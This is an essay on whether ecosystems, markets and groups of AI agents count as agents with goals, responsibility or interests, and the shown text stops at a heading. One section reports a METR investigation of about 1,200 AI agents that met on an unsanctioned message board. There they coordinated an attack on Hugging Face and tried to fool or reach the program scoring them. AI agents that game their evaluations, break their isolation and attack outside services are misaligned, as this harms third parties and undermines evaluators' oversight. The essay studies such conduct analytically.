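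Even when an ecosystem responds clearly to selection, the response may not be a property of the whole community. In the computer experiments of *Artificial selection of simulated microbial ecosystems*, interactions between different organisms usually contributed to the response, but a single dominant species often produced the effect the experimenter was selecting for when it was able to.

In all these experiments, the experimenters supply the goal. Swenson and colleagues bred one line of soil for heavy plants and another for light ones, and nothing in the soil made either result a success or a failure. Experimenters also supply the containers that separate the communities and the transfers that make them reproduce. *Community-level evolutionary processes* (Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski, 2022) therefore treats such experiments as only weak evidence that communities undergo selection in nature.

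An animal bred for people's purposes can still have goals of its own, as a sheepdog does. We have evidence of the dog's goals apart from its pedigree, because it watches the sheep and changes course when one breaks away. Nobody has shown that soil bred for heavy plants does anything comparable when a plant starts to wilt.

### Survival without offspring

Natural selection is even harder to apply to the biosphere than to a pond, because the biosphere has no offspring. Doolittle, once a critic of the Gaia hypothesis, later looked for a version that evolutionary biologists could accept. In 2014 he argued that natural selection can work through survival alone.

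Suppose that 200 planets have life. On half of them, life has a 50% chance of surviving each 100 million years, and on the other half it has a 90% chance. After 500 million years, life will remain on about 3 planets of the first kind and 59 of the second. The hardier biospheres will then make up about 95% of the total, up from half, although none has reproduced.

No biosphere has become hardier either. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, studied this process in simple models where the number on a die stands for how well a system does. The average number rose over time, but only because of which dice were left. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* raises the related concern that without reproduction and new mutations, selection can only reduce the variety that existed at the start. Waves similarly wear away soft pebbles and leave hard ones,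 but few people would call the hardness of the remaining pebbles an adaptation.

Hermida and Okasha do accept, however, that survival alone can be a real form of natural selection, and that a trait which began as a by-product can gain a function in this way. For example, young animals may move away from home to avoid inbreeding, which gives their species a wider range. If widespread species die out less often because of their range, a wide range has a function for the species.

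They object that this needs a population, and the Earth has only one biosphere. They use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. All the children in a class may be good at music because each had years of lessons, or because the school admitted only musical children. Admission explains why the class contains these children and not others, but not how any child became musical. Natural selection gives the same kind of explanation as admission. A story about one biosphere surviving repeated crises is more like the explanation by lessons, because it describes how a single thing changed.

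We also can't test whether a helpful trait saved a single biosphere. If a coin biased towards heads lands heads on its only toss, we can't tell from that toss whether the bias made the difference.

Doolittle replies that life on Earth did have rivals. Everything now alive descends from one ancestral population of cells, which lived alongside others whose descendants all died out. He thinks branches of the surviving family still compete, much as cells do in a vessel kept at constant density, where the descendants of one cell eventually replace all the others. On his view, the family as a whole may have lasted because it became diverse and widespread and because its members could exchange genes. He would count lasting longer as a form of success alongside reproduction, and an entity's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance.

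This may help explain very old features such as the shared genetic code. It gives much less support to the Gaia hypothesis because, as Hermida and Okasha point out, any rival families must have died out very early, before most of the traits the hypothesis is meant to explain had appeared. They add that if one branch of life replaced all the others, the biosphere would lose much of the diversity that helps it survive.

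### The song and its singers

*Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection* (Doolittle and Inkpen, 2018) proposes instead that selection acts on patterns of interaction, whichever organisms take part in them. Doolittle and Inkpen sum this up as "it's the song, not the singer". In the nitrogen cycle, for example, some microbes turn ammonium into nitrate, others turn nitrate into nitrogen gas, and others turn the gas back into ammonium. If one kind of microbe dies out, the substance it fed on builds up, which gives another kind that can use it an opportunity to spread. The cycle thus "recruits" replacements and continues.

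There are many cycles, so they seem to provide the population that the biosphere lacks. But Hermida and Okasha note that it is hard to tell whether two cycles are competing versions of the same thing or parts of a larger one. If Doolittle combines all the cycles into a single planetary cycle, the population again has only one member.

Recruitment is also weak evidence of a goal. When a bakery closes, its customers' unmet demand may draw another baker to the neighbourhood. The bread trade helps explain why the new baker is there, but that doesn't show the trade was trying to continue.

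### Finding stability by collapsing

In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018), Lenton, Daines and colleagues describe another mechanism, which they call sequential selection and which does not require rival biospheres. Living things sometimes destabilise their environment, causing extinctions and a reorganisation, and this repeats until a more lasting arrangement appears. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026), Arthur and Wilkinson suggest that sequential selection may apply to Gaia more directly than selection among survivors, because it concerns successive states of one system.

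A system can spend most of its time in long-lasting states even if it has no tendency to find them. Suppose a planet's stable state lasts 90 million years on average and its unstable state 10 million, and each collapse is equally likely to lead to either. An observer who looked at a random time would have a 90% chance of finding the planet in its stable state. Arthur and Nicholson found a real tendency to improve only when they added memory, so that something from earlier states survived each collapse.

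In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) compares this tendency to a gas molecule moving among connected boxes of different sizes. The molecule is most likely to be in the largest box because that box has the most positions it can occupy. A biosphere with more species likewise has more possible arrangements, and in models it is usually harder to disrupt. Lenton thinks the history of life fits this picture, since new kinds of metabolism appeared less often over time and background extinction rates fell. He also says the mechanism does not require biology, and that physicists see it in some superconductors. The gas molecule has no goal, so a trend of this kind does not show that the biosphere has one.

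Lenton's other line of evidence comes closer to selection of whole ecosystems. He describes simulations of microbes in connected flasks, where communities that happen to make their surroundings more suitable for life grow denser and spread into neighbouring flasks, displacing communities that make their surroundings worse. This works best when the flasks exchange a moderate number of microbes, since too much mixing makes the communities alike. Lenton therefore thinks "too many parents" is a problem to measure, rather than a reason to rule out selection in advance. That seems right, but measurements outside the laboratory offer little support for such selection so far. According to *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, natural communities rarely show heritable differences in how well they survive and multiply.

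## How can one tell whether many AI agents have become one?

A group of AI programs is easier to study than a forest, because a researcher can restart the group hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Nobody can rerun a forest's history to see how it would have grown without beetles. Engineers call a program an "AI agent" if it carries out tasks with little supervision, whether or not a philosopher would call it an agent. It is harder to tell when a group of these programs has itself become an agent with its own goal.

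### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

The main tests turn Daniel Dennett's intentional stance into an experiment. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues described a system both as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, and as an agent, by assuming a goal and working out what the system should do to reach it. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly the system's behaviour favours one description over the other.

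Suppose a cleaning robot passes ten junctions, each with two exits, and always takes the exit that leads to its charger. If it wants to recharge but sometimes makes mistakes, it might take the correct exit with probability 0.9. If it turns at random, the probability is 0.5. The ten turns are therefore (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely if the robot wants to recharge as if it turns at random. But a magnet pulling the robot towards the charger would explain the turns just as well.

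In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to separate these cases. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if it knew that its actions had different effects. Suppose the charger develops a fault that drains batteries. A robot whose goal is a full battery will stay away once it learns this, but the magnet will keep pulling the other robot in.

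Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this account. To have agency in their sense, a system must act towards some objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails because it has no such representation and always responds to temperature in the same way. They argue that a network of fairly simple AI agents, together with the people and tools they interact with, can have this kind of agency as a whole.

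The result of such a test depends on what one counts as part of the system. If an engineer notices the flat batteries and moves the magnet, the robot and the engineer together have adapted, though the robot alone has not. David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency always depends on a frame of reference in this way. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues object that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. But a car's speed also depends on what one measures it against, and it can still be measured objectively. Once someone has specified which programs, machines and people the system includes, whether it adapts is a matter of fact.

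Kagan and colleagues also warn that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. This is a good reason not to judge from a single game, but an experimenter can deal many more hands. The researchers propose looking inside the system instead, and argue that an agent must be able to change how it processes information as a result of its own activity. It is hard to say whether a prediction market does this. Ann and Ben's market changed how it set prices by giving more weight to whichever of them had forecast better, but the rule for changing the weights stayed the same.

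### Two programs that act as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend these behavioural tests to groups. They start with a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows to show what affects what. Each item has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A player's mechanism is her strategy, which can change when other mechanisms change, for example when the payoffs do. A player counts as an agent with a certain utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms are, she chooses a strategy that maximises her expected utility.

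By this definition, even a stone is an agent. If its utility is the same whatever happens, lying still is as good a strategy as any other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the stone. Read literally, this test still counts a system as a non-trivial agent if it has a constant utility and changes its strategy for no reason, so anyone who uses the test should also name a goal that some behaviour would contradict.

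The next step is to compare a detailed model, with all the players in it, to a simpler one in which a single agent replaces several of them. One needs a translation τ from detailed outcomes to simple ones, and a translation ω from changes in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. The simple model is valid if, for every change y that ω can translate,

τ(what the detailed model does after y) = what the simple model does after ω(y)

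so that it makes no difference whether one translates before or after making the change. (Where chance plays a part, the probabilities have to match.)

Their main example is the actor-critic method, a common way of training AI systems. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward and the critic tries to predict accurately, but neither tries to get the reward itself.

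Suppose such a program chooses the route for a delivery van. Parcels arrive on time 30% of the time by the old road and 80% by the new one. The customer tips 90% of the time if the parcel is on time and 10% if it is late. The critic, if accurate, predicts a tip with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the old road and 0.74 for the new one, so the actor takes the new road. Then the customer's working hours change, and the two tipping rates swap. The critic now predicts 0.66 for the old road and 0.26 for the new one, so the actor switches to the old road.

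A model with a single agent that wants tips predicts the same choices without a critic. Kenton and colleagues had suggested such a model, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is valid. This explains how the program can affect when the parcel arrives even though neither part has an incentive to do so in the detailed model. The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate. While the critic is still learning the customer's new hours, the van will keep taking the wrong road.

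### A shared goal is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group whose members all want the same thing may not count as one agent. Two friends, for example, might agree to meet but forget to say where, and have no way to reach each other. Meeting at the café is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the park is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each expects the other to go to the café, neither gains by going to the park alone, so they may well end up at the café. A single agent who controlled both of them would always choose the park.

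If each friend chose as though the other would adapt to her choice, both would go to the park, and so they would act as one agent. Whether a group is a collective agent therefore depends partly on how its members reason about one another. This may matter for AI agents that are copies of the same model, since each has some reason to expect the others to think as it does.

The paper also rules out collective agency in some cases. If none of the parts changes its strategy when the mechanisms around it change, the group is not a non-trivial agent either, provided that the translation loses none of the information the group acts on. The honeybee swarm seems to fail this test. If experimenters swap two nest boxes, the swarm flies to a different place, but its scouts follow the same rules as before. If a new parasite made the scouts' favourite kind of hole deadly, they would presumably keep dancing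 for it until natural selection changed their taste. By this standard, it is the bee population that adapts, over many generations. The swarm did better on List and Pettit's conditions, which do not require it to learn that a good home has become a bad one.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their method on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country's pollution is q and the world's total is Q, one of its citizens has the utility

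aq − bq² − dQ²

so she gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world's. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers reduced a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the simple model, each country is one agent with the utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its best choice is

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q

which means that it pollutes less when the world's total is higher. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes in citizens' tastes, so that it learnt to translate them into changes in A/B for each country. They then tested it on 500 new sets. As a baseline, they used a prediction that pollution would not respond to the changes at all.

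| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility, and payments give everyone a reason to report honestly. The simple model was bound to do well here because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of exactly the form it assumes, so the remaining error comes from the network's training. Under median voting, a country does what its middle voter wants. That voter is an agent, but a different citizen may be in the middle after tastes change. Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, so no one can predict the result from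 a fixed goal.

The test is also easier to pass than the table suggests. Whatever levels of pollution the countries choose, one can rearrange the formula to get

A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q

and this value of A/B makes each country's choice look like that of an agent pursuing a goal. The network was free to learn any such values, so it could in principle fit any voting rule whose results depend on citizens' tastes in a regular way, however foolish the rule. A fairer comparison would be with a network that predicted pollution directly, without assuming any goals. The agent model can more easily fail when the tastes within a country stay fixed and only the other countries change. It then predicts that the country's pollution will fall along a straight line as the world's total rises. Jørgensen and colleagues use this line to estimate D/B, and they describe the whole simulation as a proof of concept.

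### Trying the test on a market or a lake

To test whether a real market is an agent, researchers would have to say whose trades belong to it, name a goal, and use that goal to predict the effects of changes they hadn't used to choose it. Governments make some suitable changes when they tax or ban a good. The researchers would also need to change who owns what, because total demand can be inconsistent even when each buyer's choices are consistent, and a goal that fits today's totals may not fit once incomes shift. They can't redistribute wealth among bond traders for an experiment, but in a laboratory market like Gode and Sunder's, experimenters assign every trader's values and costs and can change them. They could then check whether they can predict the new prices more accurately or more simply from a goal such as balancing supply and demand than from the traders' separate aims.

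Ecologists can experiment on whole lakes, and have added fertiliser to some. For this test they would also need to define the lake's boundary, which a Markov blanket does not do by itself, and to model in detail how its plants, algae and fish respond to one another. They would then need a case where a goal predicts something that ordinary feedback does not. Suppose they pull up the plants that hold down the mud in a clear lake. If the lake were pursuing clear water, one would expect it to become clear again by some other route. If it turns green and stays green, clear water was probably not its goal. A lake is unlikely to pass the test in any case, because most of its inhabitants follow much the same rules from year to year, and parts that never change their strategies cannot make up a non-trivial agent.

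### Ten guessers and a hidden number

Before asking what goal a group has, one might ask whether it is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this on groups of ten AI agents, each running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent named a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to one another or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the group's size. After each round, they learnt only whether the total was too high or too low.

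Agents that all think alike do badly at this game. If the target is 63 and all ten agents say 6, the total is 60. If they all then say 7, it is 70, and they can go back and forth forever. They win if three say 7 while the other seven stay at 6, so their choices have to differ in complementary ways. Groups of people can solve this reliably because some members learn to react to the feedback while others keep the same number.

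Riedl measured what information theorists call synergy, which is information that several things give together but none gives alone. Suppose a lamp will be on tomorrow only if two coins show different faces today. Seeing one coin tells you nothing about the lamp, while seeing both tells you everything. One of his measures is

I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + …]

where V is how far the group's total is from the target, V′ is the same quantity one round later, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the individual guesses. I(V; V′) is the amount by which knowing V reduces uncertainty about V′. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the guesses do when one adds up what each predicts separately. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, to rule out patterns that would appear without any coordination.

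Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent also got a persona with a name, a job and a personality, and one of these agents cited its experience of "corraling cattle". The third condition added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The conditions differed more clearly in other ways. Agents with personas settled into more distinct roles, and those told to think about the others settled into the most distinct roles. The guesses of any three agents usually helped to predict the group's next error only in this last condition, and even there the third agent added almost nothing to the prediction from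 the best pair.

The groups that looked most like a team did not win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) treats the study as a model of how to check whether a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. The paper also says that performance improves only when both synergy and redundancy are present, which is a rather strong claim given the similar success rates.

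Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three gave broadly similar results, though agents running on one of them, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about the feedback. Groups running on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting in both directions. Riedl cautions that he used only one task and that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought. It does not imply a goal either, since the two coins have synergy but no goal. The experimenter set the goal in the guessing game. To test whether a group had adopted that goal, one could remove two agents halfway through a game and see whether the rest adjusted their guesses to make up the difference.

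### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The best-documented case of AI agents organising themselves outside a coordination experiment comes from July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can attack software. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found one another on an unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation organisation that sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days.

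Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they had a common interest in fooling the program that would score them. They hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing for several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The agents may simply have wanted the same thing for themselves, as people in a park do when they all run for shelter. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, which makes it even less surprising that they would reason alike.

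Their willingness to take risks for one another is better evidence of a group goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. One agent with little time left on its task set up an alert that would tell the others something about the scorer after the agent itself had stopped running. METR looked for free-riding and did not notice any. However, many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent promised to take such a risk, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead only after another agent pressed it to keep its word. The parts of a single agent do not usually need this much persuading. At least one agent refused to join the attack, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation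 of agents behavior reasoning*.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, and they spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check. The belief guided the whole group's work, but individual agents also held it, so it differs from a court ruling that none of the judges accepts.

The board had no general procedure for making decisions. One agent became a major organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed conventions for naming the owner of a shared resource, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a plan. In one team, a file that everyone depended on disappeared while its owner was silent. Another member wanted to restore it but was not supposed to write to that location, so it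 announced a countdown for vetoes and restored the file when none came. The owner later returned and thanked it. Elsewhere, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead, and others ignored requests to hold off.

In Stephanie Collins's terms, the board looks like a coalition that contained some small collectives. The team with the missing file had a way to decide as a team, at least about that file. Nobody could make decisions or promises for all 1,200 agents. After some cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, but a signature showed only which agent had sent a message and gave that agent no authority to speak for the board.

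METR relied on AI to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it warns that the AI's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents worked together. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on LessWrong criticised the terms of access as extremely restrictive.

The group was fairly robust to changes in circumstances. When one line of work looked more promising than the rest, hundreds of agents moved to it within hours. The group also survived the loss of some members. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left, and the newcomer became the main organiser.

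A much larger loss came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. All eleven main coordinators of the attack were gone by then or soon after, and activity on the board fell sharply. This drop is weak evidence that the group, unlike a bee swarm, depended on its leaders. So many ordinary members vanished at the same time that work would have slowed anyway, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents. Separating these explanations would require removing eleven coordinators from one such group and eleven randomly chosen members from another. Some of the board's habits outlasted most of its members. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and adopted its practice of signing messages.

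## Would agency make a market or an ecosystem responsible, or give it interests?

Even if everyone agreed that the bond market or a forest was an agent, it would still be unclear whether anyone could blame it for what it did, or wrong it. Responsibility and interests often occur separately. A newborn baby has interests but no responsibilities, and a company can be at fault for an oil spill although few people think it has feelings.

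### Blame for a collapsed factory

Philip Pettit ties responsibility to the capacity to respond to criticism. In *Group Agency*, he and Christian List set three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it faces a morally significant choice, it can judge which options are better, and it can act on that judgment. A wasp that stings a child is an agent on many accounts, but it can't understand what is wrong with stinging, so people avoid wasps without blaming them. A company can meet all three conditions, because its directors can discuss a moral complaint and change what the company does.

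On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people. Most of them made clothes for brands in Europe and North America. Cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank on a lower floor had sent its staff home, but managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back.

On Pettit's view, the building's owner and the managers are responsible as individuals, and a brand may be responsible as a group agent. Suppose a brand's ethics office required safe factories while its buyers insisted on prices that no safe factory could meet. Each department might have done its job well, yet the brand would be at fault for not noticing the conflict. List and Pettit think that blaming only individuals would leave some of the responsibility in such cases unassigned.

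The garment market is not responsible on this view, even though competition kept prices low. If it were an agent whose goal was to balance supply and demand, it would be in the same position as the wasp. It reacts when shoppers are angry, since a boycott reduces orders, but orders fall just as much if the story behind the boycott is false. A brand, unlike the market, could show its critics the inspection records and ask them to withdraw the charge.

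### Strangers who fail to organise

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that people can be collectively to blame even if they are not a group agent. In one of her examples, strangers on an underground train watch one man strangle another. No passenger could stop him alone, but several together easily could. Held thinks we can blame the passengers collectively if any reasonable person would see what they should do.

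In another of Held's examples, three passers-by find a man trapped under a fallen building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held blames them for failing to become a group that could choose a method, but not for failing to use the right method, because it was not obvious.

Schmid similarly argues that strangers can be jointly blameworthy if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. He thinks this knowledge matters more to collective agency than organisation does.

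The clothing brands arguably had such knowledge before Rana Plaza collapsed. In 2011 unions proposed a binding agreement under which brands would support independent safety inspections in Bangladesh. It needed four brands to take effect, and only two had signed when the building collapsed. Any other brand could say that its signature alone would have changed nothing, but two more signatures would have started the scheme. Held's argument therefore applies quite well to the brands, but less well to the millions of shoppers, who had no proposal before them and no easy way to confer.

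One can object that this blame falls on each brand separately, for not signing or not persuading others to sign. Stephanie Collins has argued that individuals in such cases can each have a duty to take steps towards forming an organised collective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes an opposing possibility, which Joel Feinberg called collective but nondistributive fault. His example was a carriage of train passengers who let an armed robber take their money. Together they could have overpowered him, but no passenger was at fault for not rushing at the gun first. The brands' case differs because signing would have cost each of them some money but not put anyone's life at risk.

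If Held is right, collective blame does not require agency, and the wasp example shows that agency is not enough for blame either. But even Held blames the people who could have organised, not a market that exists in addition to them.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong place to start with harm of this kind. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) and earlier work, she used the garment industry as a main example of structural injustice, in which many people's mostly lawful, ordinary actions together keep others in danger or poverty. In her view, courts can still punish the factory managers, but everyone who takes part in the structure also has a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it.

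Young thought that how much a person must do depends on how much power they have over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how much they stand to gain from changing it, and whether they already belong to a body that could act. A large brand has power, while a shopper has little but benefits from cheap clothes and may belong to a union or a student group that can put pressure on the brand. Young gave the workers a share of the responsibility too, because they have the most to gain from change. Some readers find this unfair to people who already bear most of the harm.

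In the foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects that forward-looking responsibility cannot stay free of blame. If someone ought to do something about sweatshops this year and does nothing, by next year she has failed in her responsibility and others can criticise her for it. This seems right, though it leaves most of Young's view intact. A shopper would then be to blame for doing nothing to help, not for the collapse.

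After the collapse, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 companies eventually joined. It had a steering committee and inspectors, and unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking its promises. The participants had created an institution that could respond to safety complaints.

### Cahen's argument against ecosystem interests

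A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The clearest cases are people and animals that can suffer, which a forest apparently cannot do. *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (McShane, 2014) explains why some philosophers think that living things without feelings can be moral patients too. Pain helps an animal avoid damage, but an amoeba avoids harmful chemicals without feeling anything. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster therefore concluded that the good for both is avoiding damage, and that pain is just one tool for doing it. On this view, a creature has interests because it has goals.

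In *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988), Harley Cahen accepted for the sake of argument that goals can give plants interests, and asked whether the same reasoning extends to ecosystems. A thing can have morally important interests of this kind only if it has goals of its own, and by-products do not count as goals. On mainstream ecological and evolutionary theory, an ecosystem's stability is only a by-product of organisms pursuing their own ends. It would be a goal only if selection had acted on whole communities. There was little reason to think it had, so Cahen concluded that ecosystems have no goals that could give them interests.

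The evidence for selection of whole communities in nature is still weak, so this step of the argument has held up well. McShane attacks the link between selection and interests, mainly the version that later writers such as Gary Varner and Nicholas Agar defended. They held that only a "unit of selection", meaning whatever has the traits that natural selection favours, has interests. Philosophers of biology now distinguish several roles that this phrase used to cover, and tying interests to any one of them would not limit interests to organisms.

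| Role in natural selection | What would have interests if this role were the test |
|---|---|
| Replicator: makes copies of itself | Only genes |
| Interactor: deals directly with the environment that selects | Organisms, groups, perhaps ecosystems |
| Evolver: shows the adaptations that result | Species or genes |

A second problem is that selection happened in the past, while interests concern the present. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but is now often a road with street lamps. Crawling towards the light helped their ancestors, but it isn't good for hatchlings drawn to a road. A defender of the argument can reply that evolution favoured reaching the sea, so the turtles' interests haven't changed and the lamps interfere with them.

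A puzzle that McShane takes from John Basl and Ron Sandler is harder to answer. If engineers built an exact copy of an evolved organism, the copy would grow, feed and heal in the same way, but it would have no history of selection and therefore no interests.

McShane adds that people are rather like ecosystems. Bacteria in the body help regulate digestion and immunity, and much human DNA may have come from viruses. If a whole made of many organisms could not have interests, people might not have any either.

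These objections show that a history of selection is a poor test for interests, but McShane accepts that they do not show that a forest has interests. Someone can also keep Cahen's distinction between goals and by-products without defining goals by their history. The engineered organism would repair a wound because its parts work together to keep it alive, whereas a burnt forest recovers because each seedling grows where it can.

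### Valuing ecosystems on other grounds

Holists, who think ecosystems matter morally as wholes, can reject Cahen's first step. Two of the best known, J. Baird Callicott and Holmes Rolston, build on the work of the American forester Aldo Leopold, who proposed in 1949 that an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things.

Callicott, in *The Land Ethic*, traces this idea to Charles Darwin's attempt to explain why people have consciences when natural selection seems to favour the selfish. Darwin's answer was that early humans depended on their groups, and groups whose members cared about one another did better. Callicott thinks that moral feeling still follows membership of a community. People learn from ecology that they share a community with soil, water, plants and animals, so they can come to feel loyalty to it, as they do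 to a country.

The philosopher John Passmore objected that belonging to a community creates obligations only if its members have common interests and recognise duties to one another, which people and bacteria do not. Rolston (1987), in *Duties to Ecosystems*, replies that this mistakenly looks in nature for something that belongs to human culture. He admits that an ecosystem has no brain or goal and does not defend itself against injury. But he thinks it would be a similar mistake to conclude that it does not count morally, because that judges a community by the standards for a single organism. He thinks the process that produces living things and keeps them going deserves respect. Cougars, for example, catch the slower deer, which makes deer faster over generations. In his view, someone who admires the deer but despises the process that shaped it has missed half the truth about life.

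Some critics worry that such views would allow people to sacrifice individuals for the whole. Rolston answers that duties to other people remain as strong as ever. It may be right to let deer starve in a hard winter after they have become too numerous, but it would be monstrous to let people starve in a drought.

Rolston compares the order in an ecosystem with that of a market because no individual arranges either one, which raises the question of whether people also have duties to markets. He warns against drawing conclusions about culture from nature, and says that "invisible hand" explanations need particular care where people can behave immorally. People also value the two differently. Many would think something had gone wrong if a city replaced an ancient forest with machines that cleaned the air equally well, but nobody would think a city had wronged its bread market by finding a better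 way to feed everyone.

An essay on OpenMind includes both Callicott and Rolston among writers who rely on a balance of nature. However, a shallow lake can be as stable when murky as when clear, which is a problem for anyone who wants to protect an ecosystem's stability.

Newman's *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy* separates functional goods from welfare goods. A lake may recycle nutrients well or badly, as an engine may run well or badly, without anything being good or bad for the lake. Newman also asks what happens when an ecosystem's value conflicts with people's welfare. Suppose the managers of a rainforest reserve ban hunting and clearing for the forest's own sake, but an Indigenous community has depended on both for generations. If the forest's value never outweighs the community's needs, that value makes little difference to what anyone should do, but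 if it sometimes does, holists have to explain when.

This demand is fair, but people have no agreed formula for resolving similar conflicts among human interests, and they do not conclude that one side's interests are unreal. Newman does not claim that the conflict refutes holism. Neither Callicott's nor Rolston's argument requires the forest to be an agent, so evidence that it had no goals would not weaken either one.

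### A river with two human representatives

The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person and settled historical claims by Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people with ancestral ties to the river. Parliament recognised the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as an "indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including its physical and metaphysical elements.

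Two people speak for Te Awa Tupua through an office called Te Pou Tupua, which exercises the river's rights and takes responsibility for its liabilities. Iwi with interests in the river nominate one of them, and the government nominates the other. Finlayson and Albert (2017) announced in *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* that Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira would be the first to serve. Three advisers support the office. A separate strategy group has up to 17 members, including representatives of iwi, local councils, conservation, tourism and an energy company.

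The legal status has limits. Te Awa Tupua received the parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned, and nobody can sell them while they remain part of the bed. But it did not gain ownership of the water. A company that wants to dam or divert the river does not need the office's consent, although it may need consent to use the bed.

Legal personhood does not settle whether the river is an agent. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. Newborn babies are legal persons, but they cannot sign contracts. The river likewise has rights that people must exercise for it.

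By creating the office, Parliament set up an organised body separate from the ecosystem. The two representatives can study evidence, make an agreement and change their minds after criticism. If they misjudge what is good for the river, the mistake is theirs, just as the overestimate of the northern cod stock was the Canadian government's. Parliament could also make the wheat market a legal person and appoint two people to speak for it and sue in its name, but farmers and millers would go on bargaining as before.

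One of the values that Parliament recognised describes Te Awa Tupua as many elements and communities working together for its health and well-being. This sounds like Samir Okasha's unity of purpose, which an ecologist would not find between an eel and the insects it eats. But another value is "I am the River and the River is me". On this understanding, the people of the river are part of the whole, and they can share a purpose and discuss it. The Act also defines health and well-being to include social, cultural and economic matters. So the legal person is not quite the ecosystem that a biologist would study, and evidence about eels cannot show that Parliament was mistaken.

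### Could an agent that feels nothing have interests?

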